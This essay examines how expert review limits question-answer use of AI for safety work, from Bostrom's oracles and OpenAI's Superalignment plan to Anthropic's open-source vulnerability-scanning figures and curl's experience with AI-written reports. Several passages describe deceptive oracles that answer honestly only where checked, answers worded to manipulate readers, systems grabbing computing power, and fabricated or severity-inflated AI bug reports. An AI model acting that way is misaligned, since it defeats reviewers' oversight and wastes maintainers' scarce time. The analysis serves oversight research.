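# How far human review limits question-answer use of AI for safety work

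## Question-answer use of AI and why checking limits it

In question-answer use of AI, an AI system returns a piece of work, such as a bug report, software patch, mathematical proof or research analysis, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to draft an email and read the draft before sending it. People who worry about very capable AI were interested in this arrangement well before chatbots were useful, because it seemed to offer the benefit of a powerful system's thinking without the risk of letting the system act.

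AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, has more work than people to do it. AI labor could fill the gap, since a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a system at once. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving AI a large share of the safety work and having experts check the results. But running more copies doesn't increase the number of experts. If a person who understands each result has to check it, the supply of usable results depends on how many hours those people have, how long each check takes, and how much of the output is good.

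### The oracle

The older literature calls a system that only answers questions an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Nick Bostrom gave a fuller account in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how people might control machines far more capable than themselves. He compared the oracle with a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and with a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range objectives in the world. He counted a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle, but his concern was with a general one that could take questions on any subject.

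Part of the case for oracles was that their operators can box them, which means cutting the system off from networks and machinery and leaving it one channel for its answers. Boxing works only partly for a genie and not at all for a sovereign. An oracle's goal could also be fairly simple: give truthful, non-manipulative answers and use only the resources provided. (Bostrom thought even this goal hard to specify, but easier than the goals of a machine that roams the world.)

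The third protection is the person who stands between the answer and any action. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could print a blueprint for people to inspect and build themselves, instead of controlling construction equipment directly. Direct control would save time, but he thought the saving hardly worth giving up the AI's confinement. More generally, he expected oracles, genies and sovereigns to differ little in speed and convenience at first, and the gains in safety to outweigh those differences easily.

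Much depends on that judgement about speed. It is plausible for one blueprint but much less so for ten thousand patches, because somebody has to read each one.

Some writers also doubted how safe an oracle would be. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, conceded that the proposal sounds safe. But he objected that a system needs goals merely to decide which facts to gather, which lines of reasoning to follow, and which of all possible responses to give. A question-answering machine powerful enough to be worth asking would therefore already be pursuing some goal. Bostrom worried more directly that the answers themselves could cause harm. Someone could ask for a plan, follow it, and cause the same disaster that a genie would have caused by carrying it out. The answer could even be the source code for a genie. An oracle with aims of its own might also word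 its answers to push readers toward those aims.

The safety of question-answer use depends on review, the work an expert does to decide whether an answer is correct and fit to use. Review protects people only as far as the reviewer understands what will happen when the answer is used, and approval without that understanding adds little more than a delay.

Bostrom knew that review could take a lot of work. He suggested asking an untrustworthy oracle for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. He also suggested building several oracles that cannot communicate and showing people only the answers on which they all agree. Deceptive oracles would have trouble giving the same false answer, because there are many possible false answers and only one true one. Where checking every answer would take too much work, he proposed checking a random sample. If every answer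 in the sample is right, most of the others probably are too.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* randomly chosen answers all pass, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Suppose experts check 300 of 10,000 answers and find no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 wrong answers that nobody has read. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one wrong answer can do. A bigger concern for safety work is Bostrom's warning that a deceptive oracle could answer honestly where it expects that people can check, and lie elsewhere. Sampling gives no information about answers that experts couldn't verify even if they drew them.

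*Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the demand on human time more clearly. A machine that waits for consent needs someone there to give it, and Grace wrote that the need for human oversight "might bottleneck the proliferation of such AIs". The severity of the bottleneck depends on how often the person has to step in. A daily check-in with a machine that does countless tasks in between would take very little time, while having to follow every decision about how the machine allocates its own resources would make it extremely slow. Grace also raised the possibility that closely overseen systems would lose out to autonomous ones, which is a separate dispute.

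### Ordinary agents in question-answer form

Most AI systems that people now use for serious technical work are agents rather than oracles. They run programs, search the web, edit files and carry on for many steps without help. People can still use them to get answers. Bostrom made the same observation about genies, which behave like oracles if people only command them to answer questions.

An *artifact* is one piece of AI output that a person can accept or reject. In *question-answer use*, the AI returns artifacts and a person decides whether to act on each one. In *autonomous use*, the AI acts on its own output without a person approving each step, for example by writing a patch and merging it into a program's code. The same model can be used in either way, depending on its permissions and the procedure around it.

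Question-answer use keeps the human decision at the end, as with Bostrom's oracle, but gives up much of the oracle's confinement. To write a patch, an agent will usually need to run the program, install other software and perhaps read documentation online. A reviewer who sees only the finished patch has approved none of these actions. Bostrom also warned that a system that searches hard enough for a solution may plan the search itself, and that such a plan could begin with acquiring more computing power or removing whatever might interrupt the work. Reviewing the patch therefore cannot be the only safeguard, though it determines what happens to the patch.

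The line between the two kinds of use also depends on whether people read the AI's output before approving it. If a manager approves every patch unread, the use is question-answer in name only, and the AI is in effect acting on its own output after a few minutes' delay.

### Plans that rely on large amounts of AI labor

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, published a plan of this sort in 2022 under the title *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the startup world, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research. Researchers would then use it to align more capable systems, so people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves, which Leike allowed they might be unable to do.

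He first argued that alignment research had more promising projects than talented people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress. The system would not have to outthink the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not have to be fully aligned either. It could do useful research without access to the open internet or the physical world, and it could still be useful if it withheld some information, as long as it sometimes gave helpful answers. Such a system would be much like Bostrom's untrustworthy oracle used for research.

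The plan depended on people being able to recognise a good alignment proposal, possibly with help from AI assistants they had reason to trust. Leike later told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In the 2022 essay, he argued that if people cannot judge alignment proposals even with AI help, they cannot judge other people's proposals either, and the field is stuck with or without automation. This argument has some merit, but it concerns whether people can judge proposals at all and offers little evidence about how many they can judge in a year. Researchers who can review a few hundred human-written papers might still be unable to keep up with a few hundred thousand.

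Leike did name a different drawback, that a system able to do empirical alignment research might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. Most of this research looks much like ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other.

OpenAI adopted the plan as company policy on a large scale in July 2023, when it published *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and gave the team four years. A podcast interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), described the same sequence of first working out how to build a trustworthy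 human-level AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. That ended the plan as a corporate project, but people still pursue the idea behind it.

OpenAI wrote in its Superalignment announcement that humans will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and it proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It also planned to automate the search for bad behavior and for problems in a model's internal workings. The team would test these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. The announcement does not specify whether people would approve each of the automated researcher's results, so it would be wrong to call Superalignment a pure question-answer plan.

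Even so, the plan ended with human reviewers. In a footnote, OpenAI counted the problem as solved only if the team could also provide evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities. However much of the research a machine does, people in those communities have to review the case for trusting the result, and their time is limited.

### What a reviewer has to establish

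A reviewer who accepts an artifact vouches that it is correct, that it answers the question someone asked, and that it will not do hidden harm when people act on it. The checks this requires vary a good deal between kinds of artifact.

| Artifact | Is it correct? | Does it answer the question asked? | Does it do hidden harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | The flaw exists, and the steps given really trigger it | The flaw matters in the way the report claims, in software that people use | The demonstration code is safe to run, and the suggested fix opens no new hole |
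| Patch | The changed program works, and nothing else breaks | The patch removes the cause of the flaw, beyond the one symptom that a test looks for | No new weakness or back door comes in with the change |
| Proof | Every step follows from earlier ones | The statement proved is the one that people meant | No odd definition or extra assumption slips through for later work to inherit |
| Research analysis | The data, code and reasoning hold up | The result bears on the safety question, and not on some easier neighbor of it | No omission or slanted advice leads people to trust an unsafe system |

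Machines can help most with checking correctness. A test suite can run a patched program, and a program called a proof assistant can check that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows. But judging whether the output answers the right question requires someone who knows why it was asked. Often only one person knows this and hasn't written it down, so a tool can't check the output against it.

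Hidden harm is even harder to check for, because the reviewer is looking for something that may not be there and has no clear point at which to stop. A reviewer can look for honest mistakes where they usually occur, but a system trying to hide harm would put it elsewhere. Bostrom's warning about answers that pass only where people can check them applies fully to hidden harm.

Selecting AI outputs for human approval makes them harder to review. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, replying to Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that the plan seemed to ignore the effects of optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer, which the commenter considered the main problem with handing alignment research to AI. This optimisation will tend to favour both good strategies and those that merely look good, and it can't separate them unless the reviewer can. Stronger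 optimisation for approval therefore requires more careful review, which increases the hours spent on each artifact while the number of artifacts is also growing.

### The arithmetic of review

Four short formulas cover most of what follows from this. All the inputs below are assumed, and chosen mainly to give round numbers.

**Throughput.** Review throughput is the number of artifacts that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time:

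artifacts checked per year = reviewer hours per year ÷ hours per artifact

If 20 experts each have 1,000 hours a year for review and an artifact takes an average of 4 hours to check, they can check 20,000 ÷ 4 = 5,000 artifacts a year. The amount of AI labor affects this total only if it changes how long a check takes. The team could also record 10,000 checks by spending 2 hours on each artifact, but if a proper check takes 4 hours, the higher count would not mean more proper checks.

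In a 2022 essay, Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas sampled from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each idea, reviewing a hundred takes about 17 hours, or two to three days' work. Reviewing a million takes about 167,000 hours, or some 110 years for one person working 1,500 hours a year. Leike allowed for AI help with the judging, which would certainly be needed for a million ideas.

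**Cost per valid artifact.** Much of what reviewers check will be wrong or useless. The valid share is the fraction of reviewed artifacts that turn out to be correct and useful:

expert hours per valid artifact = hours per artifact ÷ valid share

If checking an artifact takes 4 hours and an assumed 25% of artifacts are valid, finding each good one takes 16 expert hours, and the team of 20 finds 1,250 in a year. Doubling the valid share saves as much expert time as halving the time per check. At a valid share of 5%, the time per good artifact rises to 80 hours, or two working weeks. The hours per artifact must be an average over good and bad artifacts, because reviewers can reject some bad ones in a minute, while a plausible wrong one may take longer to check than a right one.

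**Backlog.** The backlog consists of artifacts that the AI has produced and nobody has reviewed yet:

backlog at year's end = backlog at the start + arrivals − reviews

If the AI produces 12,000 artifacts a year and the team still checks 5,000, the backlog grows by 7,000 a year and reaches 21,000 after three years. If production then stopped, the team would need just over four years to clear the backlog. If AI labor is doubled, so that 24,000 artifacts arrive each year, the backlog grows by 19,000 a year, and the team can still use only 1,250 valid artifacts a year. Once artifacts arrive faster than the team can review them, more AI labor of the same kind only lengthens the queue. The added labor has to go into making the artifacts better, making them easier to check, or selecting which ones to check.

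A queue also creates problems. Software changes while bug reports wait, so some reports become outdated, and serious flaws go unfixed while the reports describing them sit unread.

**The ceiling on speed-up.** The last formula comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that processors can share out among themselves. The rest takes as long as ever and sets a limit on the whole. The same reasoning works for research. Let *r* be the share of the work that is checking only people can do, and suppose that AI does everything else *k* times faster. Then:

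speed-up = 1 ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*)

As *k* grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*r*. With an assumed *r* of 10%, AI that is 10 times faster gives a speed-up of about 5.3, AI that is 100 times faster gives about 9.2, and AI that is 1,000 times faster gives about 9.9. The speed-up can't exceed 10, however fast the AI is. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in AI speed, and later ones add very little if the human part of the job stays the same.

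A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, since a safety team could do ten years of research in one. Hiring more reviewers would also raise total output, though qualified ones take years to train. The value of *r* can change too. It falls if machines take over part of the checking, and it rises if AI output needs more careful reading than a trusted colleague's work does.

The simple version of the formula also leaves out the share of AI results that are valid, and including it lowers the maximum speedup considerably. Suppose a piece of research takes an expert 100 hours without AI, 10 of which are spent checking. If the AI does the other 90 hours of work instantly and every result is valid, the expert gets ten results in the time one used to take. If only one result in four is valid, each valid result takes 40 hours of checking, and the maximum speedup falls to 2.5 times. At one in ten,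 there is no speedup, because finding a valid result takes the same 100 hours as producing one without AI. Below one in ten, the expert would be faster working without the AI.

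## Anthropic's scan of open-source software: 37,966 findings, 6,376 reviewed

Software flaws are among the easier AI outputs to check, because a reviewer can often run the program and see whether it breaks. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found possible flaws much faster than people can check them, and has published counts that show by how much.

In February 2026, Anthropic began using an early version of the Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in open-source software. By 22 May, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, according to its progress report from that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Project Glasswing, which began in April, also gave about 50 partner organizations access to the model so they could search their own software.

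Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so a flaw that Anthropic finds usually stays in the software until a maintainer acts.

### From candidate to patch

A finding starts as a candidate, which is either a crash Claude has triggered or a hypothesis about a flaw. Claude rates its severity as critical, high, medium or low. The candidate then joins a list for triage, a first check of whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. As Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw. If the firm succeeds, it rates the severity again and writes a report, which goes privately to the maintainers. They make their own judgement, write a fix or adapt a suggested one, and release it, after which users still have to install it.

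A flaw's severity rating can change at every step. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives an example from an analysis by Echo, a software security company. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program, critical. An outside firm lowered the rating to high, and MinIO settled on medium because an attacker would already need the system's root credential and could then only read data. The model had the code, but its rating didn't correctly account for how people run the program and whom they trust with its credentials.

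The table below combines the dashboard of 2 November with the version that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May. It covers flaws of all severities, whereas the 1,752 assessed flaws mentioned in the May progress report are only those that the model rated high or critical. The last column is calculated by dividing the increase by the 164 days between the two dates.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Added per day (arithmetic) |
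|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91.1 |
| Reviews by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27.3 |
| Flaws confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26.1 |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Reports to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 12.8 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21.3 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13.3 |
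| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers. The public may not learn of the flaw for months.

The May and November figures are not strictly comparable, because the May figures cover only Mythos Preview and the November figures cover all the Claude models that Anthropic used. Some of the increase may therefore come from the wider count. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November report totals, so the daily rates for reports are, if anything, too low.

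### How long the backlog would take to clear

The backlog here consists of candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. The following steps are all arithmetic on the dashboard's counts:

new candidates per day = (37,966 − 23,019) ÷ 164 = 14,947 ÷ 164 ≈ 91

reviews per day = (6,376 − 1,900) ÷ 164 = 4,476 ÷ 164 ≈ 27

backlog on 2 November = 37,966 − 6,376 = 31,590

time to clear it with no new candidates = 31,590 ÷ 27.3 ≈ 1,157 days, or about 3.2 years

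If candidates kept arriving at 91 a day, the backlog would grow by about 64 a day, and the firms would have to work 3.3 times as fast just to keep it level. It is fair to exclude the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, since they are no longer waiting for a firm. That leaves 28,365 findings, which is still nearly three years' work.

The average also hides a large change during the period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the firms had completed 5,008 reviews by 26 August. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, gave the number of candidates as 26,153. If both figures come from the August update, as seems likely, then between May and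 late August Claude produced 3,134 new candidates and the firms completed 3,108 reviews, so they were keeping up with new work but not reducing the existing backlog.

In the next 68 days, 11,813 candidates arrived and the firms reviewed 1,368, or about 174 candidates and 20 reviews a day. At that pace, the November backlog would take 4.3 years to clear. Anthropic updates its figures in bulk, so some of the jump in candidates may reflect late bookkeeping, and the published counts don't show why reviews slowed. Still, scanning is plausibly easier to expand than review, since a company can start more scans in an afternoon, while a security firm has to find more people to do five times as much triage.

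Across the whole period, each of the six firms reviewed about six findings per working day on average. Calculating the hours per finding would require knowing how many people the firms assigned. The overall rate of 27 reviews a day is not necessarily a maximum, since Anthropic could presumably pay for more.

Paying for more reviews would help less than the size of the backlog suggests. Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step", but the later stages are slower. The firms confirmed about 26 flaws a day, while fewer than nine a day went to maintainers after outside review, and maintainers patched about three. By November, the number of confirmed flaws exceeded the number of reports sent after review by 4,147. Somebody else had already reported some of those flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity. If Anthropic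 doubled the number of reviewers and changed nothing else, the main result might be a longer list of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most of the reports were still early in the 90 days that its policy allowed before publication. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Third, the reports were adding to the load on maintainers, several of whom had told the company that they were severely short of capacity. Some had asked it to slow down.

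The first reason is much weaker now. By 2 November every report from the May total was more than 90 days old, yet maintainers had patched only 629 flaws in total. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the 1,596 early reports, which is very unlikely, about 60% of those reports would have no known patch. Some of these will be duplicates or flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and others could have been patched silently. Still, the share of reports maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, as we would expect if the third reason matters a lot.

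### Real flaws and useful findings

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed by November. Anthropic calls this the true positive rate. It is a much looser measure than the valid share, because a finding can count as a true positive without being useful.

A finding counts as a true positive if the outside firm judges it to be a real bug, even if someone had already reported it. Bugs also count if the maintainers will probably never fix them because they lie outside the threats the maintainers try to defend against or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic warns that the firms sometimes make mistakes and that the number of true positives is only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches arrive late.

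A small test shows how much the definition of a true positive can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who look for security flaws by attacking software with permission, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of a newer Anthropic scanner. One finding was invalid, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. On the dashboard's definition, 96 of the 97 are true positives, or 99%. If duplicates don't count, the figure is 88%, which is still very good. A maintainer who won't fix some of the 85 would put it lower.

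The 94.2% figure describes only the findings that the firms reviewed. Echo argued that these were probably not a random sample, and Anthropic does prioritize the findings that look most serious. The share of real findings could be considerably lower among the candidates still waiting. Checking a random sample, as Bostrom suggested, would work well here. Reviewing 300 randomly chosen candidates from the backlog would take the firms about 11 days at their average pace. If 90% were real, the share for the whole backlog would probably be within about 3.5 percentage points of that.

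The model's severity ratings are less reliable than its judgement that a flaw exists. Of the 1,752 findings in the May progress report that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Garrity later found that, among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Of 27 flaws that Echo examined, 14 had mismatched ratings, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those. Inflated ratings are harmful when reviewers are scarce, because reviewers use the ratings to decide what to look at first.

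Garrity's criticism became harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck has a commercial interest in how people judge vulnerability data, but most of his figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, so others can check them. The ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts with a digital fingerprint of the finding, which lets outsiders verify later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the period for private repair ends.

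Of the ledger's 7,349 entries in November, Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawals and only 217 fixes. (His table gives 1,670 duplicates, but the breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds up only with 1,654.) He thought it odd that the true positive rate had risen to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals outnumbered fixes. He also pointed to the curl project, which had ruled that 19 of 34 published Anthropic reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

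He seems to have partly misread the sudden increase in duplicates, which he took as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase came largely from Anthropic cleaning up its own list. Garrity's September analysis supports the warning better, because it identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret. Some are retractions and some duplicate known issues, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details creates a new fingerprint.

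The rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November is poor evidence that the models had become more accurate. Between the two updates, the number of reviews rose by 1,368, but the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433. (The August count of 4,576 confirmed flaws matches the 91.4% rate.) New reviews alone can't account for that many new confirmations. Either Anthropic moved some earlier findings into the confirmed group, or some rejected findings dropped out of the total. Either change could be a legitimate correction.

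The ledger lists 217 fixes, while the dashboard shows 629 patches. In September the figures were 202 and 421. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since a maintainer can release a patch well before Anthropic reveals the ledger entry. VulnCheck's tracking also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity found 442 entries he could attribute to Anthropic in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A CVE entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, but 442 is roughly twice the ledger's count of fixes. The dashboard's 629 may well be right, although outsiders can't confirm all of it from the ledger.

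Garrity found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws and presented this as a reason to doubt that the findings were dangerous. This is a weak reason, because private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

### Moving the work to maintainers

Anthropic has responded to the shortage of reviewers partly by sending maintainers findings that no outside firm has checked. In May it said maintainers had requested these direct reports. In November it said that it disclosed some findings directly and that this "also happens" on request, which suggests that it now sends some without a request. Direct reports make up 63% of all the findings Anthropic has reported.

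This is in tension with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the policy that governs the program. Anthropic promises there that a report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed, and that it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending large volumes of findings. The second promise does more to protect maintainers who get unreviewed reports.

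On 8 October the company offered the direct route more widely. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidates but reviewed only about 6,000, and that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The new service, OSS Scanner, periodically scans a project for free and sends the results straight to its maintainers. They can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which might prevent some errors that come from not knowing how people use a program.

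Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. Three and a half weeks later, the dashboard showed only 3,225. Duplicates appear to be the main reason for the difference. According to its notes on the November update, Anthropic had found that many reported findings duplicated other findings of its own. It had stopped counting these, along with some withdrawn ones, which lowered the total for direct reports. Adding the ledger's 1,654 duplicates to 3,225 gives 4,879, which is consistent with "nearly 5,000".

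This reconciliation is an inference that assumes nearly all the duplicates had gone out as direct reports. If that's right, about a third of the unreviewed reports described a bug that another Anthropic report also covered. Maintainers may have needed only a few minutes to recognize each repeat, but they had the least time to spare.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the scanner as a service for projects that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports. One example is OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit because an engineer can verify them immediately. Removing the outside firm saves time for projects like this and may lose little,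 but faster reports have no obvious benefit for a project that is already behind.

The arrangement is still question-answer use, because the maintainers decide what to change. But it gets more findings reviewed only where maintainers have spare time beyond what the outside firms could supply. Otherwise, it just moves findings from Anthropic's backlog to the maintainers'.

Anthropic's third response was to shorten its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the period before Anthropic makes a flaw public would fall from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity, and to 45 for everything else. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer a report within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator.

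According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), Anthropic argues that the old disclosure norms assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. In its view, neither assumption still holds, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, is also shortening its deadline, to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028.

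Rediscovery is a real danger, because keeping a flaw secret protects no one if attackers can find it themselves. But the claim about the speed of fixes is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, where about three patches a day have been appearing. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days if a project had only one. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of more than seven each. A small team that needed two weeks for each flaw and handled them one at a time would take 14 weeks to fix seven.

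Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It says it will send guidance with each report, and a patch or mitigation where possible. It has also given maintainers 30 extra days on serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day limit. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. A report from the scanner can therefore wait indefinitely, unless Anthropic later validates it and starts the deadline period.

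### Organizations that fix their own code

Companies patched vulnerabilities in their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for companies to scan their own code, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day in the open-source program. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies were fixing code they owned, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure.

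The user still inspects the changed lines in each patch the tool prepares, and Anthropic promises on its *Claude Security* page that "Nothing ships without your approval". So the higher number doesn't require autonomous use. Many companies can review patches at the same time, each with paid engineers who know their own system. These engineers don't have to persuade a stranger that a flaw matters, and they may immediately recognize a flaw in their own system that an outside firm would have to explain to them in an unfamiliar program.

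The comparison is loose, however. Anthropic didn't say how many customers there were or how hard the flaws were to fix, and a thousand companies fixing two easy flaws each would produce almost the same total as a few companies fixing hundreds of hard ones. Approval also doesn't show how closely anyone read a patch, and judging AI-written patches is harder than reproducing a bug.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser is more informative because it concerns a single product. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox is also open source, so being open source doesn't by itself explain why other projects patch slowly. Mozilla has staff it can assign to fix vulnerabilities, which many small projects lack.

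The largest figures come from a survey of Glasswing partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that the partners had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects added 5,500 from April to October. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only a limited number of partners supplied data.

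If the partners' engineers properly checked all 129,000 findings, they reviewed more than 1,000 a day, roughly 40 times the pace of the six outside firms. That would be strong evidence that review can grow when many organizations take part. But the partners supplied their own counts, and "verified" could mean anything from a careful reading to an automated test. The figure also counts vulnerabilities found, and the number fixed may be much lower. In Echo's July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said the biggest barrier to better software supply chain security was detecting more flaws than they could fix, so owning the code evidently doesn't eliminate the backlog.

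Anthropic also said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is over 28 times the number of patches in its open-source program, though an internal "security issue" could be something as simple as a wrong setting. The total also doesn't show how much of the checking people did. If engineers reviewed each fix, this would be one of the largest examples of question-answer use so far, but it would instead show how much an organization can get done through autonomous use if automated tests approved most of the fixes.

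## Open-source maintainers who receive AI-written security reports

Anthropic's counts show how many reports reached maintainers but little about the work of judging them. The fullest account of that work comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and works on it full time, regularly publishes what its security team receives. The team has seven members, including him (Stenberg, 2026).

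### From fabricated reports to accurate ones

In 2025, the curl team received a report every 50 hours on average, already more than double the rate of earlier years, according to *Nödrop* (2026), an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. curl ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported real vulnerabilities, and amateurs were sending in whatever a chatbot had given them, perhaps in the hope of a reward. Stenberg (2026) examined one of these reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk. The function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist, and both the crash and the debugging session that documented it were made up.

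*AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a post on a personal blog, gives figures for the worst period. The share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%. In January 2026, 20 reports arrived in 21 days, seven of them within 16 hours, and none described a real vulnerability. curl ended the bounty on 1 February and moved its reports from HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

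The number of reports dropped at first, though a few fabricated ones still came in, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February 2026. Good reports then started to arrive. In his email of 11 April, he counted seven reports in a week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, and put the year's rate at a little over double that of 2025. Elektroniktidningen reported that month that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were ordinary bugs. By late May, when Stenberg (2026) described the strain on the team in *The pressure*, curl was getting more than one report a day and had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, with half the release cycle still to go.

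Stenberg mainly credited better tools for the better reports, though the end of the bounty may also have driven away people who only wanted money. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* (2026), he pointed out that HackerOne had changed almost nothing that could explain the improvement and that many other projects saw it too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, dated the change to about the same time. According to the blog post on AI bug reports, he wrote in late March that "the world switched", meaning that AI reports had gone from junk to genuine within weeks.

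By October, Stenberg considered the fabricated reports practically gone (*ignore the slop*, 2026). AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, and most of them were accurate. He called this a much harder problem than the fabricated reports had been.

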